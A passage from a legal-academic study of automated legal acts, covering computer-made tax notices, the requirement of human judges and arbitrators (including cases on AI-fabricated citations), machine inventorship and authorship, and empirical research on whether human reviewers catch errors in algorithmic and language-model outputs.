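These laws combine three designs: allowing automation only where a statute permits it, excluding discretionary decisions, and making a decision null if a safeguard is missing. Permission in national law can also matter under Article 22 of the GDPR. The result for the tax office's notice in case 3 differs under each design, depending on what the computer had to decide.

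A computer may assess tax by applying fixed rates to the income that employers reported. If a statute permits automated assessments, the notice is an assessment even though no official considered it. It is an act of the tax office or the named official, depending on the wording, and the deadline for objecting runs from when the taxpayer receives it. Without express permission, a taxpayer could argue from *Pintarich* that there was no decision at all. But that argument would be very hard to use, because Australian tax law treats a notice of assessment as conclusive evidence that the Commissioner properly made the assessment. This somewhat favours the tax office, which could disown its letter to Pintarich, while taxpayers can hardly deny that an assessment exists.

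A rule that excludes discretionary decisions from automation does not affect this notice, because applying the formula involves no choice. It would if the taxpayer had claimed a deduction that depended on an official's judgement.

Under a nullity rule like the French one, a notice that does not mention the algorithm is null, even if every figure is correct. The office can usually send a corrected notice, so the taxpayer may gain only time. But if the period for assessing the tax has already expired, she may not have to pay the tax at all. Because the office uses one template for everyone, a missing sentence could affect every notice it sent that year. That gives the office a strong reason to check the template, but it is a severe penalty for an omission that may have harmed nobody. A taxpayer who ignores a null notice and misses the deadline for challenging it may still have to pay.

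Suppose she filed late because she was in hospital, and the office "may" waive the penalty if this would be fair. She asks for a waiver and the computer refuses. Under a general permission like Sweden's, the refusal is not invalid merely because a machine made it. If the program had no way to take account of her illness, she can argue that the office failed to consider her case. She could argue the same if an official had ignored her letter. Under a narrower statute, whether the computer may refuse depends on whether the permission covers waivers. Wording like the NDIS bill's would be wide enough to cover a power to waive tax penalties, but a provision for calculating tax would not.

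Where the law bars computers from making discretionary decisions, the refusal is unlawful and an official has to consider her request. She should still object in time, because an unlawful refusal is not necessarily void. A strict bar would also prevent a computer from granting obvious waivers. Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion when it is clearly and unambiguously for the person's benefit, which seems sensible here. The computer could waive the penalty when hospital records confirm her stay, and pass every other request to an official. The legislature could also make the waiver a bound decision by providing that anyone in hospital on the filing date owes no penalty.

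The French nullity rule alone gives her little protection. If the office discloses the algorithm, the refusal can stand even though no person has read her explanation. A person will read it only if she appeals, which she may not do if the penalty is small.

None of the designs settles who pays for a mistake. A taxpayer who objects successfully normally gets the overpaid tax back, but not always the cost of objecting. In Germany, for example, a taxpayer who wins an objection within the tax office usually still has to pay her own accountant.

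## Judgments, awards, inventions and works that need a human

A legislature can let a computer assess tax, and the assessment then has legal effect even though no official considered it. But courts and registries often refuse to recognize judgments, arbitral awards, patents and copyright when no person did the work. Their reasons vary by field, and only some could apply to contracts.

### Decisions reserved to judges

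Italy has one of the clearest rules. Article 15(1) of Law 132 of 2025 (quoted in Rivacrugnola 2026) reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. Judges may still use AI for other work. The article does not specify what happens to a judgment that breaches it. Under Italian civil procedure, a party normally has to appeal to challenge a defect in a judgment, and the judgment stands if nobody appeals in time. A judgment that the judge did not sign is one exception, so a missing signature may be a more serious defect than a judge's failure to reason through the decision. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law.

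China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in a December 2022 opinion. Under the opinion, AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The opinion instructs courts on how to work, so it is less clear that a litigant could rely on it to overturn a judgment.

City Lawyer gives four reasons why judicial guidance in the UK, Canada, Australia and the United States takes the same position. Judicial power belongs to human judges, judges cannot delegate the duty to reason and decide, litigants are entitled to a human decision, and outsourcing the reasoning would undermine accountability. The first three largely restate the rule, but accountability is a justification for it, because a defendant usually cannot refuse to deal with a court and needs someone to answer for the result.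 The rule also requires that the human be the judge, so a clerk who secretly decided the case would breach it just as a program would.

A breach may change little, as the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) shows. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father sought to appeal. His lawyers then found eleven discrepancies in the judgment, including several references to a case that does not exist. Counsel had not supplied any of them.

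All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two declined to discuss AI, and the father's counsel accepted that the errors did not make the order a nullity. Justice Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

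Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that such a right is difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. In one dispute, a father's lawyers discovered that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, but only because they checked the citations. If the cases had all been real, the father would have had almost no evidence of how the judge reached the decision.

### How an award becomes enforceable

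An arbitrator cannot force the loser to pay, so a winner whose opponent refuses has to go to court. The 1958 New York Convention, which has more than 170 parties, makes this possible across borders. The winner takes the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in a country where the loser has assets. That court must enforce the award unless one of a few listed grounds for refusal applies, and it may not reconsider whether the arbitrator was right.

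The Convention does not define an arbitrator or expressly require a human one. A loser could argue that a machine's output is not an "award" at all, but four of the listed grounds seem more promising:

1. The tribunal or the procedure was not what the parties agreed. This fits a case where they appointed a person and a machine decided.
2. The loser could not present its case, for example because the machine relied on material that neither side had seen.
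3. A court in the country where the arbitration took place has set the award aside.
4. Enforcement would be contrary to the public policy of the country where the winner seeks it.

The losing party can rely on the first ground only if the parties had not agreed to a machine arbitrator. If they had, local law may still be an obstacle. Mayer Brown cites Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, which allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. The article belongs to the rules on domestic arbitration, so its effect on an international award is less certain. A court elsewhere might also treat human judgment as a matter of public policy, though courts usually interpret that ground narrowly.

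The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting does not fill the gap. Wolters Kluwer's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting and the Road to Automated* argues that the Model Law could support automated steps in performing the arbitration agreement, such as fixing hearing dates. But once the tribunal is in place, its authority to decide comes from arbitration law as well as from the contract.

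### The Quebec annulment

Quebec's grounds for annulling an award closely resemble the Convention's. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million. After a half-day hearing, arbitrator Michel Jeanniot dismissed the claim because the provider had missed the agreement's 90-day deadline by years. Judge Martin Sheehan could not annul the award for bad reasoning, because courts cannot review the merits of even a legally tenuous award.

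The procedural ground succeeded. According to Mayer Brown, every legal authority cited in the award was fictitious: a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award. Sheehan inferred on the balance of probabilities, without expert evidence, that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide. He compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help an arbitrator but may not take over the reasoning, and accepted that an award could stand despite "minimal or peripheral" use of AI. Sookman (2026) attributes the ruling to the principle that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision.

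Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account, saying that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for supporting authorities and did not check them. If so, a person did decide the case, and his failure was more carelessness about sources than delegation. The judgment is easier to defend as a response to an award whose legal reasoning had no real support than as proof that a machine decided the case.

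The rule against delegating judgment is older than AI. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls writing the first draft of an award in 1999 as a trainee lawyer assisting an arbitrator. The losing company challenged the award, and South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. The test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment". The parties had agreed to the assistance, and he had directed and revised the draft.

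### LaPaglia and the AI arbitrator

An American challenge on similar grounds ended without resolving the issue. LaPaglia, a customer of the games company Valve, lost an arbitration and petitioned a federal court in California in April 2025 to vacate the award. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. LaPaglia alleged that the award contained facts from outside the record, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

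He also relied on ChatGPT output that classified the award as probably AI-generated. This is one reason The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy". A language model's output is very weak evidence of who wrote a text. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, because it raised no federal question and involved less than $75,000. The court therefore did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

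A future challenge would be difficult because the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court vacate an award only for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough.

The American Arbitration Association openly offers an AI arbitrator. In November 2025 the association and its international division announced that the tool was available for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and its use is voluntary. The tool summarises each side's submissions, the parties check the summary, and the tool drafts an award. A human arbitrator then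 reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The association expects this to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. In September 2026 Milo still described the service as being for low-value construction disputes, though the association hopes to extend it.

The design deals with the consent problem, since parties who opt in cannot easily complain that they expected a person to write the first draft. How much the reviewer reads determines whether she still exercises her own judgment.

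California may have barred the AI arbitrator. Senate Bill 574, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), became law on 30 September 2026 and should take effect in January 2027. It prohibits an arbitrator from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, with no exception for parties who consent. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an earlier version that arbitrations based in California could not use the tool. Its conclusion is probably right if weighing the evidence in a draft award counts as part of deciding. The association could reply that the parties gave the tool its task, so the arbitrator delegated nothing.

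The new section does not specify what happens to an award that breaches it. Horton also thinks a categorical ban on AI could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally prevails over state rules that interfere with arbitration. Californian legislators were less strict with judges. An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose any reliance on generative AI in a ruling, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), but the final version does not.

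### The unread award in case 4

In case 4, a language model wrote the award, and the arbitrator signed it but never read it. Because the signature is genuine, the award will normally stand until a court sets it aside. The losing party has to apply to the court quickly. In Quebec the limit is three months from receiving the award, and the claimants in *ARIHQ* filed only a few days before it expired.

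Signing the document makes the arbitrator answerable for it, but the reasoning is still the model's. The order in case 1 belongs to the manufacturer even if nobody there saw it, but the supplier in that case bargained for valves, whereas the parties to an arbitration bargained for someone's judgment. If they appointed a named person and agreed to nothing else, they almost certainly did not agree to accept only that person's signature.

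A Quebec court would probably annul the award if the loser could prove these facts. An English court would also ask whether the irregularity caused substantial injustice. The winner might argue that any competent arbitrator would have reached the same result, and that argument could succeed on a plain point such as a missed deadline. The loser's main difficulty is proving the facts, because arbitrators deliberate in secret and the use of a model may leave no trace if the cases it cites are real.

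A successful challenge leaves the parties to arbitrate again. The challenger may recover some of the court costs, but the cost of a second arbitration is harder to recover. English law, for example, protects arbitrators from liability unless they acted in bad faith. Signing an unread award while charging for a decision is arguably bad faith.

The parties could have chosen a machine openly. Where arbitration law requires a human arbitrator, they might agree to pay whatever sum a program calculates, as businesses already agree to accept an accountant's valuation. The result could bind them as a term of their contract, but the winner would have to sue on that contract and could not enforce the result under the New York Convention.

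### An invention without an inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested the legal status of machines in patent and copyright law. In 2018 he applied for British patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his case in December 2023.

The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, which the judges took to mean a natural person. The right to a patent starts with the inventor, and anyone else, such as an employer, must show how the right passed to them. Thaler argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges held that this principle does not extend to an invention, which is not a physical thing. Without an inventor, there was no right for Thaler to acquire.

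The judges in Thaler's case did not have to decide whether someone who uses AI as a tool can be an inventor, because Thaler had always denied being the inventor. A company that names an engineer who set the problem and recognised the solution may well get its patent. This gives applicants a reason to overstate what the engineer did, and a patent office will rarely be able to check.

### A picture without an author

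Thaler also sought American copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it. In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges reasoned that under the Act authors own property, copyright usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and an author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights, none of which makes sense for a machine. They refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author himself, because he had not properly raised it before the Copyright Office.

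On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force but does not mean the justices agreed with it. Schneider describes the refusal as the end of the road for Thaler, "at least for now", in *The Final Word?* (2026).

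People who create something with AI can still obtain copyright in the United States. The Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works with some AI-generated material, after applicants disclosed that material and described their own contribution. Chinese courts have been more generous about what counts as a contribution. In one case, a man who had chosen details of an image through his prompts won an infringement claim against someone who reused it.

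### Britain's computer-generated works

Section 9(3) of the UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years.

Section 9(3) is an attribution rule, like the one that makes the manufacturer the buyer in case 1. It applies when no human created the work, and it assigns the work to someone. In the United States, a work with no human author has no copyright to assign. If Thaler's picture had no human author, he would therefore have a plausible claim to copyright in Britain but not in the United States. British patent law has no equivalent of section 9(3), so he could not use the same argument for the food container.

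The section also raises the familiar question of whether the author is the user or the provider. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government says that the author of a general-purpose AI's output is usually the person who wrote the prompt. But in a 2006 case about a computer pool game, an English judge held that the author of the images on the screen was the person who had devised the game, not the player. Someone who types three words into an image generator may be more like the player than the Government suggests.

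A deeper problem is that section 9(3) applies only to original works. British courts now call a work original if it is its author's own intellectual creation and reflects personal choices, and a work without a human author can hardly meet that test. The Government thinks a court would try to give the section some effect, because Parliament clearly intended it to have one, but no case law shows how.

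In March 2026 the Government proposed to remove this protection unless evidence of its value emerged. About 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions in its online survey opposed keeping the protection, though many responses came from the creative industries. Removal requires legislation, and that summer RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* still described removal only as likely.

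The dispute is largely about what copyright should encourage. In 1988, when computer-generated works were expensive to produce, ministers wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. The Government now argues that such works cost very little and that copyright should reward human creativity. It adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment without a similar rule. This comparison is weak evidence because much else affects where companies invest, but the point about cost is persuasive. British law already protects a sound recording regardless of creativity, even one of birdsong, because that right rewards the producer's investment.

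### Which reasons carry over to contracts

The parties' choice of a person is also a good reason to require one in a contract, as when a framework agreement makes large orders depend on a manager's confirmation. Their choice equally supports automation when both sides prefer it. It does not justify a general rule that contracts need a human, because most people who order valves have not bargained for anyone's personal attention.

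The concern for legitimacy that supports requiring a human judge mostly does not apply to contracts. A judge can take someone's house or decide where her children go to school without her consent. A contract binds people who accepted it, and a supplier has no right to have its offer considered fairly, or at all. The concern has some force where one side holds real power over the other, as when a platform dismisses a driver. But the driver needs a person to hear his side, and invalidating every contract the platform's software made would not give him one. Arbitration falls between judgments and contracts, since the parties choose it but rely on courts to enforce the result. This may explain why French law does not leave the choice of a machine entirely to the parties.

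The aim of rewarding human creation, which supports a human requirement in copyright and patent law, does not apply to contracts. Copyright and patents restrict what everyone else may do, so a legislature can reasonably ask for a human contribution in return. If it refuses protection to a machine-made picture, the person who wanted the exclusive right goes without it and everyone else may copy the picture. Refusing to recognise a machine-made contract, by contrast, could impose a loss on a supplier who had already shipped the goods. Both rules can apply to the same transaction. A design firm's software can sell an AI-generated logo under a valid contract, but the customer may have no copyright with which to stop a competitor from using it.

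## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Laws that require human review mostly assume that the reviewer will notice and correct the machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen relied on officials using their discretion to depart from the machine's output, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the research available then that people could not reliably do what any of these policies asked. Newer studies of people reviewing language models, and a large Swedish trial of breast screening, have had more mixed results.

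To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly whether she or the machine is right, dare to overrule it, and have both the time and the power to do so. If a loan officer met each of these five conditions 80 per cent of the time, and the conditions were independent (an unrealistic assumption), she would catch only about a third of the bank's wrong refusals.

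### Noticing that something is wrong

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong output despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives examples of both from breast screening. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, starting with ten correct ones to build trust and then making 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. Wrong advice can therefore mislead even experts, but the experiment didn't measure how often this happens in clinics.

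In a smaller study, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. They detected a median of 71 per cent of the cancers the AI missed when working without it, and 39 per cent when working with it. A missing alert may therefore do as much harm as a wrong one. This also means a tax office can't rely on officials to find errors if they see only the cases its program flags.

One remedy is to warn and train reviewers, and Article 14 of the AI Act partly relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. In a newer trial, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult a language model's suggestions. Those given suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given unmodified ones. The training did not prevent the problem, though it may have helped somewhat, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

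Deference to machines as such may not be the main reason reviewers miss machine errors. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, in which participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias: participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selectivity. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare-benefits system had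 made officials more alert. This is plausible, but one experiment after the scandal can't establish it.

In another experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such reviewers may well catch errors that conflict with their own views, but they will tend to miss errors they share.

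### Judging who is right

A reviewer who doubts a machine's output still has to decide whether her own view is better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

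Participants were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. Yet participants followed neither system closely. They chose the applicant the AI had graded clearly better only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Although reviewers rejected much of the good advice, they accepted enough bad advice to change the outcome. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

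One difficulty with human review, Green points out, is that organisations adopt machines because they outperform the staff, then ask the same staff to check them. American judges can depart from defendants' risk scores, but they often do so to detain people whose scores favour release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when a technical fault gave child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the scores against other information they had about the families.

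### Reviewing language models

Most of this evidence concerns scores and simple recommendations. A language model can also supply fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to recognise.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In their first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 per cent of them correctly. Showing people arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall. In the second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better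 of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

A newer study with physicians is more encouraging on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

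When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but they give legislators reason to doubt that giving reviewers more explanation will help them find errors.

The study's counts also imply that the model was right in about 87 per cent of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. In another trial, described by Sánchez, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 as without it (a median of 76 per cent against 74), while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which working with AI led to better diagnosis than using conventional resources, but not clearly better than using the AI alone. Where the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, review may therefore reduce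 overall accuracy, even if it catches some serious mistakes.

Physicians act on faults they can see. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they rejected a model's reasoning as circular or invented in 50 cases, and in 49 of those they did not rank its final output first.

### Daring, time and power

After the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring AI advice that was correct. For an employee with no guidance, agreeing with the machine is probably the safer choice.

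Research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that people are less prone to automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions, and more prone when tasks are complex or time is short. Time is a particular problem with AI agents that carry out long tasks alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. In a comparison the paper cites, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in unaided accuracy, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39 per cent of its work and the other 30 per cent.

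The power to override the machine is the easiest of these conditions for a law to supply. Some reviewers lack it, such as the Australian aged-care assessors, who could not change the funding level a program had set. But the American judges had full power to depart from the risk scores and often used it badly.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed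 between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Earlier results had shown that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the images. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

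Several features probably made this work. The risk score directed the second reader to where most of the cancers were. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that a pre-release version of such software put more than 85 per cent of cancers in the highest tenth of scores. A radiologist can also check a mark on an image quickly, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and two years of follow-up revealed the cancers they had missed. The trial tested these features together, so it can't show which mattered most.

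In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 of those 120 results got worse because the reader adopted the AI's error.

The rule for combining human and machine judgements strongly affects the results. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, using AI to sort cases kept cancer detection steady and reduced recalls for further tests by 11 per cent. When AI replaced one of the radiologists, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 per cent rise. The large rises occurred in programmes that recalled every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different design, in which the radiologists first read each case without seeing the AI's result,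 which protects that reading from automation bias. If the AI's score is high enough, the case goes to a joint discussion even when the radiologists found nothing.

A bank that reviews loan refusals has few of these advantages. A credit score does not show the loan officer where in the file to look for a mistake, and the bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### A person and a machine as a new system

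In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that legislators often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees a weakness in the machine, adds a person who doesn't have it, and expects the strengths of both. But the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. For example, someone supervising a self-driving car has little to do until it fails, so they may not be watching the road as an ordinary driver would.

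In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its human operator failed to catch the system's error. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) recount in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the car had driven itself for 19 minutes, while the operator was supposed to keep her hands hovering above the wheel. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified her. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The operator had been looking down. An attentive driver might have braked in time, but the design made inattention likely.

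Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three designs by how much a person's input can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice after the machine finishes its work. In "involved interaction", the two exchange input repeatedly, and the person's answers affect what the machine does next. A loan officer who can only release or block a refusal is doing trivial monitoring. If she can approve the loan, refuse it or offer a smaller one, the design is endpoint action. If she can also correct the applicant's income and ask the model to reassess the file without a disputed debt, it is involved interaction.

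The distinction comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. A question to the person is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option to stop doesn't count. Under this definition, completing a screen with twenty confirmation boxes may still be trivial monitoring.

The same paper sorts failures into five groups: faults in the machine, in the workflow, in the interface, in the person, and in outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Workflow faults include too little time or power, and personal faults include automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. Chiodo and colleagues find all five groups in the Uber case.

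They favour involved interaction because it lets the person see and influence intermediate steps, but they accept that this makes it harder to tell whose input caused a bad result. The evidence that more interaction improves review is also thin. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people who exchanged more than one message with a model about a factual question were less likely to answer it correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but a law still should not treat the amount of interaction as a measure of quality.

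### Who takes the blame

Adding a reviewer also changes who takes the blame when something goes wrong. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

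Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who complained of "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but the people who chose the system had far more influence over how often such mistakes would occur.

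Green argues that oversight rules can therefore do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame the staff. This argument is convincing for a system as poor as Detroit's, but less so for one that is usually right and whose reviewers catch a fair share of its errors.

### What a law would have to specify

The legal test of meaningful involvement already requires authority, competence, information and time, but doesn't specify how much of each or for what purpose. Crootof and colleagues would start with the purpose, and they list nine roles a person may have, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity and slowing a process down. A loan officer needs the underlying data to find mistakes in a score, but one whose role is to hear the applicant needs to be able to talk to her, and may do this well even if they are bad at finding mistakes.

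To help the officer catch errors, the law could require them to read the file and record a provisional view before seeing the model's answer. Green cites experiments in which this kind of step helped, but physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did the same and still abandoned some correct answers. The Allegheny case suggests that the officer also needs information beyond the score, such as a conversation with the applicant.

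The law should also limit how many files an officer handles and protect her from penalties for disagreeing in good faith. Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreeing easier than overriding. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove much of that imbalance.

Most importantly, the deployer should have to test whether its reviewers find errors, for example by planting known mistakes among their files. The test must also count correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If officers correct 30 of those mistakes but also reverse 4 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, they add 38 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 58. A legislator might still accept this, since 30 people get loans they should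 have had and the bank bears much of the cost of the other 38. Deciding sensibly whom to protect requires knowing both figures.

Green would go further for public authorities, requiring an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval, before using the algorithm. Public approval fits a private bank less well, but a regulator could require the same evidence. The law would also need to hold the bank, rather than the individual officer, responsible for a poor result, and require it to improve the review or stop using the model. Otherwise the bank could record that its officers missed most of the planted errors and still have them sign off on the model's decisions.

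## The arguments for and against making validity depend on a human

A rule that makes validity depend on a human goes further than a duty of human oversight, because a firm's contracts usually stay in force when it breaches an oversight duty. The reasons for having a person review loan refusals therefore do not by themselves show that an unreviewed refusal should be invalid.

A rule that makes validity depend on a human decision must also define what counts as one. People choose a system's goals and training data, so almost every automated act depends partly on human choices. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Huq (2020) concludes that such a right makes sense only as a rule about timing, under which a person must exercise judgement after the machine produces its output. A validity rule needs the same timing requirement, or almost every automated act would satisfy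 it.

### Whether a legal act needs a will

The oldest argument for a human requirement treats a legal act as a declaration of will.

1. A legal act is valid because it expresses someone's will to change a legal position.
2. A machine has no will.
3. If a machine produces an act and no person decides on it, the act expresses nobody's will.
4. The act is therefore invalid.

Critics mostly attack the third premise, arguing that the user's will may be general and formed in advance. Gilbert + Tobin describe a proposal by the commentator Oliver to treat setting up a contracting program as an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. Kern reports a similar view among German writers, who hold that putting an AI system to work shows a general intention covering everything it does.

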